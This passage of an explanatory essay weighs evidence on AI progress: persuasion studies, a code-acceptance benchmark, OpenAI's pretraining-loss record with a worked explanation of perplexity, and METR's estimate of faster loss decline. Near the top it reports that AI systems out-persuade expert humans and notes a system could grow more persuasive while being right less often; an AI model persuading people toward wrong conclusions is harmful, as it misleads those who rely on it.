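Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Few engineers at AI companies could match a champion debater, so the systems are very probably more persuasive than their makers too. But a system could become more persuasive while being right less often.

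In programming, the trade AI companies know best, AI systems still fall short of experienced people by at least one measure. In October 2026 the coding company Cognition launched *FrontierCode 2.0*, which grades AI-written changes to software on whether the project's maintainers would accept them. Code that works can still be clumsy or fit badly with the rest of the project. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November, the best result in Anthropic's comparison. On this measure, about half its work would fall short of a standard that experienced programmers set and regularly meet.

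Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom thezvi quotes on the Riemann proof, thinks the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". The record so far fits that fairly well. A checker can confirm a proof, an expert can redo a calculation, and a charity can count its donations, but a maintainer's approval depends partly on taste. Understanding AI raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding, in which case "smarter" would still be the wrong word for them.

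### A faster fall in training loss

Outperforming people at mathematics does not show that machines are improving machines. The most direct evidence from practice is OpenAI's record of how well its successive base models predict text, published in November 2026 in *Perplexity and Intelligence*. A base model is a language model trained only to predict text. In *AI #197*, thezvi mentions that OpenAI suggested using text prediction to track progress in AI.

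The model reads text it has not seen, in this case OpenAI's own code, and gives a probability to every possible next fragment. Its loss on a fragment is log₂(1/p), where p is the probability it gave to the fragment that came next. If it gave that fragment a probability of one half, the loss is 1 bit, and if it gave one eighth, the loss is 3 bits. The average of those two losses is 2 bits. Perplexity expresses the average loss as a number of choices. An average loss of 2 bits means a perplexity of 2², or 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely fragments each time.

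METR calculated from these data that the loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). This is surprising because gains usually shrink. For example, if every doubling of computing power removes 5% of the avoidable loss, and that loss starts at 1 bit, the first doubling removes 0.05 bits and the tenth only about 0.03.

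Extra chips alone therefore probably don't explain the faster fall in loss. If computing power normally doubles twice a year, a sevenfold faster fall would take at least 14 doublings a year, or about 16,000 times as much power. Something else probably improved, such as the training data, the design of the networks or the training method. But the loss would be the same whether the improvement came from people, from AI systems, or from people who had more time to think because AI was writing their code. It could also be a one-off gain, like removing duplicated text.

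OpenAI wrote that AI could conceivably bring an avalanche of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, so it was describing a future possibility. The published curve does not establish that AI caused the present acceleration, because it does not show how fast the loss would have fallen with the same chips and researchers but without AI's help. A lower loss also does not translate directly into ability, since a model can get better at predicting code without improving as much at deciding what code to write.

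Even if AI did cause the acceleration, people in the laboratory supplied the chips and data and decided what to build. People also wrote the 4,000 problems for OpenAI's model and the conjectures on djbinder's list. A mathematician with 45 years' experience argues in Nautilus' *From Solving to “Digesting”* (2026) that choosing the right question is a separate skill. The mathematician thinks current models would not have known to look for compressed sensing, for example, the mathematics that made MRI scans much faster. A system left to itself might therefore run out of good questions while it could still solve more. No laboratory has published the results of running a system this strong for long without people, new problems or an outside test.
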